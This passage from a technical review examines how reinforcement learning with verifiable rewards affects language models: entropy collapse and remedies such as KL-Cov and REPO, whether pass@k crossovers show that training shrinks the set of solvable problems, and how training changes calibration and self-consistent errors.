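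$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i A_i - p_j A_j$$

If both answers are correct, their advantages are equal, and the more common one becomes more likely relative to the other only because it is more common. Suppose the model starts out solving a problem correctly with algebra 60% of the time and with geometry 10% of the time, and gets it wrong the other 30%. By the time wrong answers have fallen to 3%, the equation gives a ratio of algebra to geometry of about 19 to 1, up from 6 to 1.

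Maximizing expected reward causes collapse when answers earn unequal rewards, because the objective's maximum puts all the probability on the best ones. Sinha and colleagues conclude that it makes collapse inevitable whatever the algorithm, which is too strong for equally rewarded answers. Natural policy gradient pursues the same objective, but its logit changes don't include the factor p, so two such answers keep their ratio. When equally rewarded answers do drift apart, the cause is the update rule. This drift slows as the model improves, because the advantage of a correct answer here equals the share of wrong answers, which is shrinking.

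Both teams propose changing the reward. GX-Chen and colleagues give rare correct answers a bonus that exactly offsets their lower starting probability. In the example, at β = 0.1, the reward for geometry would rise by 0.1 × ln 6, or about 0.18, and the best policy would then use both methods equally often.

Sinha and colleagues divide each answer's reward by its frequency in the sampled group, a method they call inverse probability scaling. If six of eight samples give one correct answer and one gives another, the six earn 1.33 each and the seventh earns 8, so both answers have the same total weight. In theory, training then leads the model to give each answer a probability proportional to its reward. On a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, GRPO concentrated on one region, while the scaled version found all four.

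Neither technique automatically preserves different ways of reasoning. The bonus applies to whole replies, so it can equalize the probabilities of two phrasings of one approach as readily as those of two different approaches. Inverse probability scaling distinguishes replies only by their final outcome, so if a mathematics problem has only one right answer, it treats all correct solutions alike.

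### Ways to hold entropy up

The other main remedies act on the updates to individual tokens. Clip-Higher is the simplest, because it only changes one threshold. With it, a rewarded token with probability 0.01 can rise to 0.0128 in one batch instead of 0.012, and these small differences add up over many batches. But its effect is hard to control, and Petrenko and colleagues saw entropy grow without limit in some runs. It does nothing in strictly on-policy training, where the model draws a new batch after every update and r therefore stays at 1.

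Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, both from Cui and colleagues, target the tokens that contribute most to the covariance. Both methods multiply how far each sampled token's log-probability is above the batch average by how far its advantage is above the average advantage. When the product is large and positive, the update is likely to narrow the distribution. Clip-Cov picks a small random share of the tokens with high products and, as *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) explains, gives them no update. KL-Cov still updates the tokens with the highest products but adds a KL penalty that keeps them close to their previous probabilities. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) applies this penalty to 0.02% of tokens.

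Cui and colleagues report in verl's *Recipe* (2025), published with the training library, that KL-Cov holds entropy at more than ten times the value where it levels off under ordinary GRPO. The table gives average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| Clip-Higher | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

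The gains are larger for the bigger model and on harder problems. On AIME 2024, KL-Cov raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score from 21.8 to 36.8. Scores improve even though the covariance estimate predicts changes at single tokens poorly. It may be enough for the estimate to identify some of the most extreme updates.

An entropy bonus adds α·H to the objective, which rewards the model for keeping its distributions spread out. A fixed α is hard to set because entropy still collapses if α is too small, and if it is too large, entropy rises sharply and the bonus can outweigh the reward for correct answers. Jin and colleagues used an adaptive version that applies the bonus only when entropy falls below a target. It raises the bonus's coefficient slightly at every step below the target and lowers it at every step above.

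Petrenko and colleagues build the correction into the advantage. Their method, REPO (regulated entropy policy optimization), uses

$$A' = A - \beta\,(\ln p - \mathbb{E}_p[\ln p])$$

In the three-token example, with β = 0.1, an advantage of 1 becomes 0.96 for the token with probability 0.7 and 1.15 for the one with probability 0.1. An advantage of −1 becomes −1.04 and −0.85, respectively. The correction therefore strengthens rewards and weakens penalties for rare tokens, which directly reduces the covariance. A controller doubles the strength of the correction when entropy is below its initial level and halves it when entropy is above. If the strength gets very small, its sign flips, so the controller can also push entropy down. The practical version needs only the probabilities of the sampled tokens, whereas an exact entropy bonus needs the probabilities of every token in the vocabulary.

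Petrenko and colleagues tested REPO on competition mathematics and on AppWorld, a benchmark in which a model completes everyday tasks by writing code that operates apps. REPO and a version of Clip-Higher with an adjustable threshold both kept entropy steady and scored higher than the methods they modify. But with the more precise number format, a strictly on-policy algorithm with no explicit entropy control scored highest on AppWorld.

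Xu and colleagues estimate how much each token's update will change entropy. In each batch, they then scale up the updates that raise entropy and scale down those that lower it until the totals match. If the predicted decreases add up to 3 and the increases to 1, the method multiplies the increases by 1.5 and the decreases by 0.5, so both come to 1.5. Unlike Clip-Higher, it works in strictly on-policy training.

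Some methods meant to encourage exploration can make entropy fall faster. Several give larger advantages to tokens in high-entropy contexts, where the model is least certain. Hao and colleagues point out that updates in these contexts change entropy most, in either direction, so larger advantages speed up the fall if entropy is already falling. They observed this with two such methods. Their method instead reduces the weight of tokens whose predicted entropy change is too large.

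Chen and colleagues question whether entropy should stay level. They adjust the clipping thresholds to each token's probability and change them during training, so that entropy rises early, while the model explores, and falls later, as the model settles on what works. Another schedule lets entropy drop to 20% of its initial value before pushing it back up. They report better results than with standard GRPO, which suggests that the timing of the fall matters as well as its size.

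### Which entropy is worth keeping?

Two models can lose the same amount of entropy with very different consequences. The model in the earlier example, which answers with algebra 60% of the time, with geometry 10% of the time and wrongly 30% of the time, has an entropy of 0.90 if all wrong answers count as one outcome. After training, one version uses algebra 86% of the time and geometry 14%, and no longer makes mistakes. Another uses algebra 86% of the time, never uses geometry and is still wrong 14% of the time. Both versions have an entropy of 0.41.

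Yu and colleagues tested whether overall entropy reliably predicts performance. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on 8,000 problems, using six algorithms that produce very different entropy levels. Higher entropy was neither necessary nor sufficient for better results. An algorithm called GTPO drove entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training, yet the smaller model solved 61.0% of MATH500 benchmark problems, compared with 63.8% under GRPO and 48.6% before training. With Clip-Cov, the smaller model had one of the lowest final entropies and the best average score. KL-Cov preserved more entropy but did worse than GRPO at 3 billion parameters, though it came first at 7 billion.

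Wrong answers had higher average entropy per token than correct ones for every algorithm at both model sizes, and the difference remained among answers to the same questions. An algorithm that preserves entropy everywhere may therefore mostly preserve uncertainty in wrong answers.

But some useful variety disappeared as well. Yu and colleagues measured the effective number of correct strategies and found that it fell in every trained model they could assess, to between 84% and nearly 100% of its starting value. GTPO kept the least at both model sizes, 84% and 86%. Its accuracy on single attempts was close to GRPO's, so a test of single answers would have missed this loss. EP-GRPO, another of the six algorithms, kept the most strategies at both sizes but had the lowest average accuracy at 3 billion parameters.

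The exact rankings deserve little weight because Yu and colleagues trained each model only once, all the models came from one family, and several of the benchmarks are so small that a single problem changes the score by about three percentage points. The GTPO result is more robust because MATH500 is larger and the fall in entropy was extreme. It shows that a model can reason well on a single attempt without high entropy throughout training.

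Petrenko and colleagues averaged over several runs and found that models with higher entropy during training tended to end with higher accuracy. The link was stronger on AppWorld than on mathematics. They suggest that Qwen models had already learned most of what they needed for mathematics and only had to use it more consistently, whereas AppWorld required them to discover new behavior. If so, entropy helps more when the base model rarely succeeds, because the model then has more new behavior to discover. Jin and colleagues found no general relation between entropy and average accuracy. Over training, the correlation ranged from −0.89 on a coding benchmark to +0.63 on an instruction-following benchmark.

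Holding entropy up also doesn't prevent other failures. In Yu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter run with Clip-Cov, accuracy on MATH500 fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps. The model's answers grew until they hit the length limit, and the share with a properly marked final answer dropped from 95% to 1%. Because nearly every attempt failed, the advantages were zero and training had no signal to help it recover. Verma reports similar results from practice. One group of runs kept its entropy while accuracy zigzagged, and another used Clip-Cov but still suffered a collapse in response length. Some low-entropy runs, meanwhile, were improving normally.

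When entropy falls, an engineer therefore needs to check what the model is losing. The fall may need no remedy if accuracy is rising and the model still uses several correct methods. If the model is losing correct methods, the algorithms above can slow the loss, but setting a target for total entropy doesn't guarantee that those methods will survive.

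## Does reinforcement learning shrink the set of problems a model can solve?

Suppose a base model solves problem A on 50% of attempts and problem B on 5%. After reinforcement learning, it solves A on 90% and B on 0.1%. The table shows pass@k, the chance of at least one correct answer in k attempts, averaged over the two problems.

| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.5% | 45% |
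| 2 | 42% | 50% |
| 3 | 51% | 50% |
| 16 | 78% | 51% |
| 64 | 98% | 53% |

The trained model does better with one or two attempts, but the base model does better with three or more. Researchers call this reversal a pass@k crossover. The trained model has a 94% chance of never solving problem B in 64 attempts, but it would almost certainly solve it at least once in 5,000.

Crossovers occur in real models, but many published ones are too small to distinguish from chance. In the best-measured cases, the trained model loses about 3% of the problems and gains about 1%. On some other tasks, reinforcement learning clearly expands the set of problems a model solves.

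### The 2025 crossovers

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models, mostly from the Qwen2.5 family, with versions trained by RLVR. In mathematics, coding and visual reasoning, the trained models did better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine percentage points at k = 128.

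In one reinforcement learning run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 kept falling. A comparison on Minerva suggests that this happened because training increased both the number of problems the model solved on nearly every attempt and the number it never solved.

Yue and colleagues also conclude that the base models could already produce the trained models' solutions. On AIME 2024, a set of US math competition problems, the base model solved nearly every problem that its trained version solved. The base model also assigned fairly high probabilities to the trained model's solutions, although this check covered only two problems. In practice, a base model's ability to solve a problem is useful only if it finds a solution in a feasible number of attempts.

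Lost entropy explains only part of the gap in pass@k between the base model and the trained model. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower. Six reinforcement-learning algorithms gave similar results.

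Training on another model's solutions had a different effect. A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on reasoning written by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every k. This fits the earlier retraining results, in which improvement depended on information from outside the loop.

### Longer training and sound reasoning

One reply is that most runs stop too early. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the ProRL team, which trained a small model for an unusually long time on varied tasks, suspected that earlier experiments had covered a single domain and ended before real exploration began. The team found new reasoning patterns after long training, but also acknowledged some losses in pass@k.

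Wen and colleagues raise a different objection, which is that pass@k counts lucky answers as successes. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses at a problem have a 64% chance of including the correct answer. They therefore count an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct.

They applied this stricter measure to Qwen2.5-32B and a version trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. A smaller language model judged each solution's reasoning several times. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the DAPO-trained model led at every k up to 1,024. It had little advantage on two easier benchmarks and none on Minerva.

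Wen and colleagues also show how rewarding only correct answers can improve reasoning. Suppose 20% of a model's solutions use sound reasoning and the rest use flawed reasoning. Sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time, and flawed reasoning 30% of the time, so the average reward is 0.42. GRPO then gives sound solutions an average advantage of +0.97 and flawed ones −0.24, so training favors sound reasoning.

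This result describes the average effect on training problems, so a sound but rare method can still disappear. Flawed solutions that happen to reach the right answer also earn the full reward. In a training run by Wen and colleagues, the model learned to answer most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial share of those solutions contained flawed reasoning.

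Guessing can't explain every crossover. Yue and colleagues read the base model's correct answers to the hardest problems it could solve in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one solution used valid reasoning. They also found crossovers in coding, where a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. The stricter measure shows that ordinary pass@k can overstate base models' ability on AIME, but that evidence comes from one pair of models and two sets of 30 problems.

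### Testing whether the curves really cross

Both sides of this debate took the crossing curves at face value. Yang (2026), in *When pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, tested whether the crossings could be due to chance. The analysis, from September 2026, uses the difference between the two models on the same problems:

$$D(k) = \text{pass@}k_{\text{trained}} - \text{pass@}k_{\text{base}}$$

A crossover means D is positive at some k and negative at a larger one. Separate error bars at each k can't establish a crossover because the errors at different k are related. The estimates at k = 50 and k = 51, for example, use the same samples, so their errors are almost identical, and a few unusual problems in the benchmark can shift a long stretch of the curve at once.

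Yang therefore estimates how far the whole curve could move by chance. Yang gives each problem one random weight, applies it to that problem's results at every k, and repeats this 4,000 times. This produces a band that should contain the entire true curve 95% of the time. Yang certifies a crossover only if the whole band lies above zero at some k and below zero at a larger k.

Yang tested nine public RLVR models on 1,000 problems, with limits of roughly 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer. Six of the nine curves visibly crossed zero, but only one model, a version of Qwen2.5-7B, met the criterion. The top of its band fell below zero only from k = 114, and by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The result did not hold after a correction for testing several models. Yue and colleagues had used four of the nine models, including this one, as evidence.

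A model can fail this test and still have a crossover, because 1,000 problems are often too few to detect a small one. In simulations based on ProRL's results, even a less demanding test, which checks only for a loss at some k, detected the loss 21% of the time. Detecting it reliably would take about 8,000 problems.

Adding problems improves the chance of detecting the loss far more than adding attempts at the same problems. For another model, Yang compared two ways to divide about a million generations. The test had an 88% chance of detecting the loss with 4,000 problems and 128 samples per problem from each model, but a 49% chance with 1,000 problems and 512 samples per problem.

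### Token limits and the cleaner test

An answer that reaches the token limit before finishing counts as wrong. Base models often write longer answers than their trained versions, so a tight limit can understate what they can solve. Yang tested DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for mathematics, on the same 1,000 problems at three token limits.

| Token limit | Base answers that hit the limit | Trained answers that hit the limit | Crossover |
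|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | None |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | Visible but not certified |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | Certified |

A short token limit can also bias the comparison against trained models. In a coding test with a limit of 2,000 tokens, 50% of the base model's answers hit the limit, compared with 61% to 82% for two trained models. Both trained models did worse than the base model at every k. At 8,000 tokens, both had a higher pass@1 than the base model, and neither showed a certified loss.

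For a cleaner test, Yang collected 1,060 competition problems and removed any that overlapped with DeepScaleR's training data. Yang then set the token limit at 32,000 and drew 128 answers per problem from each model. The table shows how many percentage points each trained model gained or lost relative to its base model.

| Trained model | Change in pass@1 | Change in pass@128 | Certified crossover |
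|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | Yes, with the first loss between k = 11 and 61 |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | Yes, with the first loss between k = 12 and 63 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | No |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | No |

These are the strongest results on public models, and they confirm that crossovers can be real. ProRL had one despite long training, at least on mathematics. The two larger models had no certified crossover, but they also differed in base model and training, so this doesn't prove that size protects against one.

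### Problems locked onto a wrong answer

When k equals the number of samples per problem, the difference between the two models is a simple count:

$$D(n) = \frac{\text{problems gained} - \text{problems lost}}{\text{problems tested}}$$

Of the 1,060 problems tested, DeepScaleR lost 33 (3.1%) that its base model had solved at least once in 128 attempts, and gained 12 that the base model had never solved. This is a net loss of 21 problems, or 2.0%. ProRL also lost 33 and gained 11. Yang calls the lost problems "locked".

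Yang reports that the crossover disappears when the locked problems are left out. This must happen at k = 128, because removing every loss leaves only gains. Comparing equally difficult problems is more informative. The base model solved two AIME problems on exactly 14 of 128 attempts each. After training, ProRL solved one of them 105 times and the other never. The results were almost the same in each half of the 128 attempts, so the difference was not due to sampling chance.

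The evidence is weaker for problems at the edge of the base model's ability. The base model solved 27 problems exactly once in 128 attempts. DeepScaleR never solved 59% of these and ProRL never solved 44%, while the typical success rate on the rest was seven times the base model's. But if a problem's true success rate stayed at 1 in 128, another 128 attempts would all fail 37% of the time. Some of these apparent losses are therefore probably bad luck, but others clearly are not, since 13 of the 22 problems that ProRL lost in an earlier test remained unsolved after 4,352 attempts each.

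On the locked problems, the trained models usually gave a complete but wrong answer. More than 99% of attempts ended normally, and a single wrong answer accounted for 51% to 58% of attempts, compared with 32% on similarly hard problems that had not locked. In about half the cases, this answer was also the base model's most common wrong answer. On one olympiad problem whose answer is 179/250, 125 of 128 attempts gave 89/125. In its written reasoning, the model identified the overlap between two regions that accounts for the difference, then dismissed it.

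Yang also gave ProRL the opening of a correct solution to nine locked problems. With the first 128 tokens, none of 288 attempts succeeded. With 4,096 tokens, which was most of the solution, 17% of attempts succeeded, but the model still never solved five of the nine problems. The model therefore struggled even when it was given a correct start.

According to Yang, two equally difficult problems can end up so differently because their wrong answers are distributed differently. Suppose a base model gives the right answer to each of two problems 10% of the time. On the first problem, all its errors are the same wrong answer, while on the second they are spread evenly over 90 wrong answers, at 1% each. If training on other problems sharpens the model by squaring its probabilities and rescaling them, the probability of the right answer falls to about 1% on the first problem and rises to 53% on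 the second.

This explanation fits the broader pattern in the data, where hard problems did not get uniformly worse. Once Yang allowed for different outcomes at the same starting difficulty, the average success rate improved at nearly every difficulty level, while the success rate on a small group of problems dropped to zero.

Yang then compared training methods on one base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Four versions trained with GRPO and one trained with supervised fine-tuning attempted 3,000 new problems, with up to 4,096 attempts at each of the hard ones. All four GRPO versions fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts per problem. At 4,096 attempts, they had solved 10 to 17 fewer problems than the base model, while the fine-tuned version had solved 24 more.

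The fine-tuned version's lead was statistically secure at every k, but only one of the four GRPO crossovers was. Fine-tuning raised pass@1 about half as much as the GRPO version with that crossover did. Fine-tuning also used reference solutions, which gave the model information that it had to find through its own attempts under GRPO. The number of distinct final answers per problem fell from 18.2 in the base model to 8.6 after fine-tuning and to about 4 after GRPO.

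### The "no free lunch" theorem

In October 2026, Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, offered a theoretical reason to expect such losses. In Liu's model, a language model has a fixed set of strategies that it uses across all problems. It picks strategy j with probability w_j, and that strategy solves problem x with probability q_xj. The chance of solving the problem is

$$p_x = \sum_j w_j\,q_{xj}$$

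Training shifts probability towards the strategies with the best average results. Since the probabilities add up to one, this must make some other strategies less likely.

The theorem's main assumption, exclusivity, is that each strategy is the only one that can solve some of the problems. Any change in the mixture makes at least one strategy less likely, so the model becomes less likely to solve the problems that require it. Every gain in pass@1 therefore comes with a lower success rate on at least one problem.

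For example, suppose a model uses algebra 80% of the time and geometry 20%. Three problems can be solved only with algebra and one only with geometry. The right strategy always works, so average pass@1 is 65%. If training raises the share of algebra to 95%, average pass@1 rises to 72.5%, but the success rate on the geometry problem falls from 20% to 5%. Average pass@10 falls from 97% to 85%.

A developer could limit the damage by requiring the model to keep at least some fraction of its original success rate on every problem. In this example, abandoning the geometry problem would raise pass@1 by 10 percentage points. Requiring the model to keep half its original success rate on that problem would reduce the gain to 5 points, and requiring it to keep the full rate would eliminate the gain. Liu proves that under exclusivity, pass@1 cannot improve unless the success rate on some problem falls.

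A loss on one problem isn't enough to produce a crossover. Liu must also assume that the problems the base model finds hardest can be solved only by strategies with below-average results overall. If a generally successful strategy also works on those problems, training can increase its use, and the base model may never overtake the trained one.

Without exclusivity, even the first conclusion can fail. In this example from Liu, it fails even though each strategy is the best one for some problem.

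| | Strategy 1 | Strategy 2 | Strategy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | 100% | 90% | 96% |
| Problem 2 | 90% | 100% | 96% |
| Problem 3 | 50% | 50% | 100% |

A model that uses strategy 1 for 60% of its attempts and strategy 2 for the rest solves the three problems 96%, 94% and 50% of the time. If it switches entirely to strategy 3, it solves them 96%, 96% and 100% of the time. Its success rate doesn't fall on any problem, because strategy 3 is nearly as good as strategies 1 and 2 on the problems they specialize in.

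Liu also proves a version of the theorem that allows some overlap between strategies, but each strategy must still be far better at its own problems than the others are. For example, if there are five strategies and each solves its own problems at least 80% of the time, the theorem applies only if every other strategy solves those problems less than 10% of the time. Whether the strategies of real language models are this specialized is an open empirical question.

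A more basic limitation is that the success rates q_xj never change. In Liu's analysis, training affects only how often the model chooses each strategy. It can't make the model better at carrying one out, for instance by reducing algebra mistakes, and it can't create a new strategy. Liu's conclusion that reinforcement learning can't widen the range of solvable problems therefore depends on assumptions that exclude two of the main ways it could do so.

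Some evidence supports the idea that training changes which strategies a model uses. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the methods that a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model used on 240 questions before and after reinforcement learning. The average number of distinct methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method that didn't appear in any of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. Sixteen answers are too few to show that the base model never used those methods, but training at least made some rare ones common.

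### When coverage grows

Promoting rare methods can increase coverage. Cheng and colleagues trained the same Qwen3 model on mathematics and tested it on BoxNet, a task the base model rarely solved. Pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and pass@1024 rose from 34% to 51%. But they more often found that pass@1 rose while pass@1024 fell, especially in mathematics.

Both the training data and the base model affected the outcome. On CodeContests, a set of programming problems, training on mathematics alone changed pass@1024 in the opposite direction from training on a mixture of mathematics and code. When Cheng and colleagues trained a Gemma model on the same mathematics problems, its pass@1024 on BoxNet rose even though its pass@1 fell. A higher pass@1 is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for wider coverage.

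The clearest increase in the set of problems a model can solve comes from training a model to write program specifications, precise statements of what a program should do. In *AuxSpec*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on examples and then applied reinforcement learning. On 300 test problems, pass@256 rose from 85.7% before reinforcement learning to 96.3% after it. Within 256 attempts, the final model solved 33 problems that the model before reinforcement learning did not, and failed on one that the earlier model solved. With eight attempts per problem, the final model already exceeded the earlier model's pass@256.

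The reward probably helped, because Wang and colleagues gave partial credit for intermediate steps, such as getting through compilation. In specification writing, every attempt failed in 37% of the groups, so the model could not have learned from those groups with a pass-or-fail reward. Partial credit produced differences in reward within 88% of them, so the model could learn from problems it had not yet solved. The model also practiced repairing failed attempts using error messages and feedback from model judges.

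The gain may be smaller than it looks, for two reasons. First, the comparison starts from the fine-tuned model, and fine-tuning had damaged some of the original model's abilities. Its AIME 2025 score fell from 84.1% to 31.0% after fine-tuning, then rose to 69.3% after reinforcement learning, so some of the added coverage could be recovered ability. Second, language models helped judge the specifications, and reviewers confirmed only 90 of the 100 accepted outputs they checked. At k = 256, a single wrongly accepted attempt makes a problem count as solved, as a lucky guess does on AIME. But such errors can raise both models' scores, and a split of 33 problems to one is far too lopsided to be chance.

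Coverage can also grow because a model wastes fewer attempts. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, to predict what it would observe after each action. In one control experiment, they set the reward for each prediction by a coin flip. Pass@64 on the household tasks still rose from 56.2% to 87.2%.

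A random reward contains no information about which predictions are right, so the improvement must have come from other effects of the training. The model's behavior suggests some of them. After training, the share of its steps that failed to produce a valid action had fallen from 63% to 20%, and the share it spent repeating itself had fallen from 25% to 2%. When Che and colleagues based the reward on what the model would have observed, pass@1 was 37.3%, compared with 30.4% for random rewards, but pass@64 was no better. Wider coverage therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned more about the tasks.

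The training algorithm also affects whether coverage shrinks. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared GRPO with evolution strategies, which make randomly altered copies of a model, score each copy, and shift the model's parameters towards the better ones. After training on school-level word problems, models trained with GRPO scored below the base model at both pass@16 and pass@32 in 15 of 18 comparisons. Evolution strategies raised average pass@1, pass@16 and pass@32, though pass@1 rose less than with GRPO. Both methods used rewards from an automatic checker, so this kind of reward doesn't by itself make coverage shrink.

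Changes to GRPO may achieve something similar. *Flat-RLVR* (Kim, Lee and Yoon, 2026) reports better pass@256 without a loss of single-attempt accuracy when training favors parameter settings where small changes to the parameters barely affect performance. Neither study used Yang's test, so some of the smaller differences could be noise.

### What the results say about larger systems

These controlled comparisons used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and the certified crossovers all come from 1.5-billion-parameter models working on mathematics. Yang's GRPO runs lasted only 100 updates. The results show that reinforcement learning can make some solvable problems practically unsolvable for such models, and that under specific conditions it does the opposite.

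By late 2026, frontier systems had solved major open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, so these results do not set a ceiling on what such systems can do. The proofs don't show how much reinforcement learning contributed, or whether the same systems also lost problems that their base models could solve. Answering that would require comparing each system with its own base model on the same problems, with enough attempts and a generous token limit.

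## Does a model with less varied answers become overconfident?

A narrower model is overconfident only if its confidence has risen further than its accuracy. Suppose training raises a model's average confidence in its answers from 70% to 95%. The new confidence is justified if the model now gets 95% of them right, but the model is overconfident if it gets only 75% right. Reinforcement learning usually raises confidence and accuracy together, at least on tasks like those in training, so a fall in entropy alone doesn't show that a model is overconfident. Studies more consistently find that confidence becomes a worse guide to which answers are right.

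### Measuring calibration

A well-calibrated model gets 80% of its answers right when its confidence is 80%. The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

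Here is the calculation for 100 answers in three bins.

| Average confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Confidence is | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 14 | 70% | 20 points too low | 0.040 |
| 80% | 30 | 24 | 80% | right | 0 |
| 95% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 25 points too high | 0.125 |
| Total | 100 | 73 | | | 0.165 |

Another measure, AUROC, depends only on how answers rank by confidence. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. A model that is right 70% of the time and gives every answer 70% confidence has an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5. Its confidence is accurate on average but doesn't help a user decide which answers to check.

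### Three readings of confidence

Researchers measure a model's confidence by its token probabilities, by a percentage it writes next to its answer, or by how often repeated samples agree.

When next-token distributions sharpen, the sampled tokens have higher probabilities, so confidence based on token probabilities rises almost by definition. This measure also depends on wording, so a model that always gives the same answer can score low because it can phrase that answer in many ways.

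The confidence percentage a model states is part of its generated text, and no formula ties it to the entropy of the model's answers. A model could put nearly all its probability on the reply "Canberra, 60% confident". Its answers would then have very low entropy, but its stated confidence would be moderate.

Agreement is measured on final answers, not on wording or method. Twenty different solutions that all end in 12 agree completely, so a loss of variety changes this measure only when the final answers become less varied.

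*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) argues that agreement among a model's answers should be a calibrated guide to accuracy after ordinary pretraining, because next-token training penalizes a model whose probabilities don't match the frequencies in its data. The argument covers questions like those in the training data and assumes the model can predict from a question how its own answers will be distributed. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration after RLHF, DPO or RLVR, though it doesn't rule it out.

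### When every sample agrees on a wrong answer

Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer to a question 60% of the time. Twenty samples will almost certainly include other answers, which warns the user that the answer may be wrong. If training raises the wrong answer's share to 99%, all 20 samples agree 82% of the time, and the results look just like those for a question the model reliably gets right. Yang found an example of this in an olympiad problem where the model converged on one wrong answer.

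Concentrated errors also undermine majority voting. If a model is right 45% of the time and its errors are spread evenly over eleven wrong answers, a vote among 21 samples almost always picks the right one. If all its errors are the same wrong answer, the vote is right only 32% of the time, worse than a single sample. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports this effect in small models on hard science problems. Neither agreement nor token entropy reliably showed which problems would benefit from a vote.

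In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent when 15 random samples all have the same meaning as the model's wrong top answer. They tested semantic entropy, a detector that groups sampled answers by meaning and measures the entropy across the groups. For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, its AUROC was 0.88 when the errors varied between samples and 0.46 when they were self-consistent. The definition causes much of this drop, since it selects errors on which the samples agree, and semantic entropy relies on disagreement. More worryingly, varying errors became rarer in larger models, while self-consistent ones stayed about as common or increased slightly.

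A second model can help detect self-consistent errors, where a model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues trained a detector on the internal states of both the answering model and another model reading its answer. Adding the second model's states raised the AUROC for detecting Llama-3.1-8B's self-consistent errors on science questions from 0.73 to 0.83, even though they had trained the detector on a different set of questions.

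Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, which leaves the parameters unchanged. On the MATH-500 benchmark, turning reasoning on raised the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem matched from 38% to 51% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 30% to 49% for the 32-billion-parameter one. The chance rose in all ten comparisons across five benchmarks. It also rose on problems that both modes got wrong at least twice, so the increase isn't only a result of comparing different problems.

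Yet voting remained about as useful with reasoning on. The share of problems with fewer than half the samples correct fell from 37% to 14%, leaving far fewer on which concentrated errors could mislead a vote. On MATH-500, voting closed about a quarter of the remaining gap to perfect accuracy whether or not the models reasoned. The experiment shows how reasoning affects errors, but it doesn't test the effect of reinforcement learning, because Althoubi switched a mode rather than training a model.

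### What happens to confidence during training

Jin and colleagues measured the average log-probability per token of right and wrong answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Before training, right answers generally had higher probabilities. After GRPO, both kinds were more probable and the gap between them was narrower. This effect weakened as the entropy bonus increased. It was strongest with a negative coefficient, which rewards low entropy, weaker without a bonus, and weaker still with each of two positive coefficients.

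This experiment is an intervention, although Jin and colleagues claim only a potential correlation. But part of the result is close to automatic, since the bonus acts directly on the token probabilities used to measure confidence. The narrower gap is also hard to interpret because log-probabilities can't rise above zero. If right answers average −0.20 and wrong ones −0.30, dividing both by four shrinks the gap from 0.10 to 0.025 without changing which answers rank higher. The experiment also covered only one model, and its results don't include ECE.

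In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, with its thinking mode off, on mathematics problems for about 120 steps of GRPO. Its average confidence on AIME 2024, based on token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to over 0.98. They also report an overconfidence error, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. The table shows averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

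| | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities: accuracy | 49.0% | 60.4% |
| Token probabilities: ECE | 0.311 | 0.248 |
| Token probabilities: overconfidence error | 0.312 | 0.362 |
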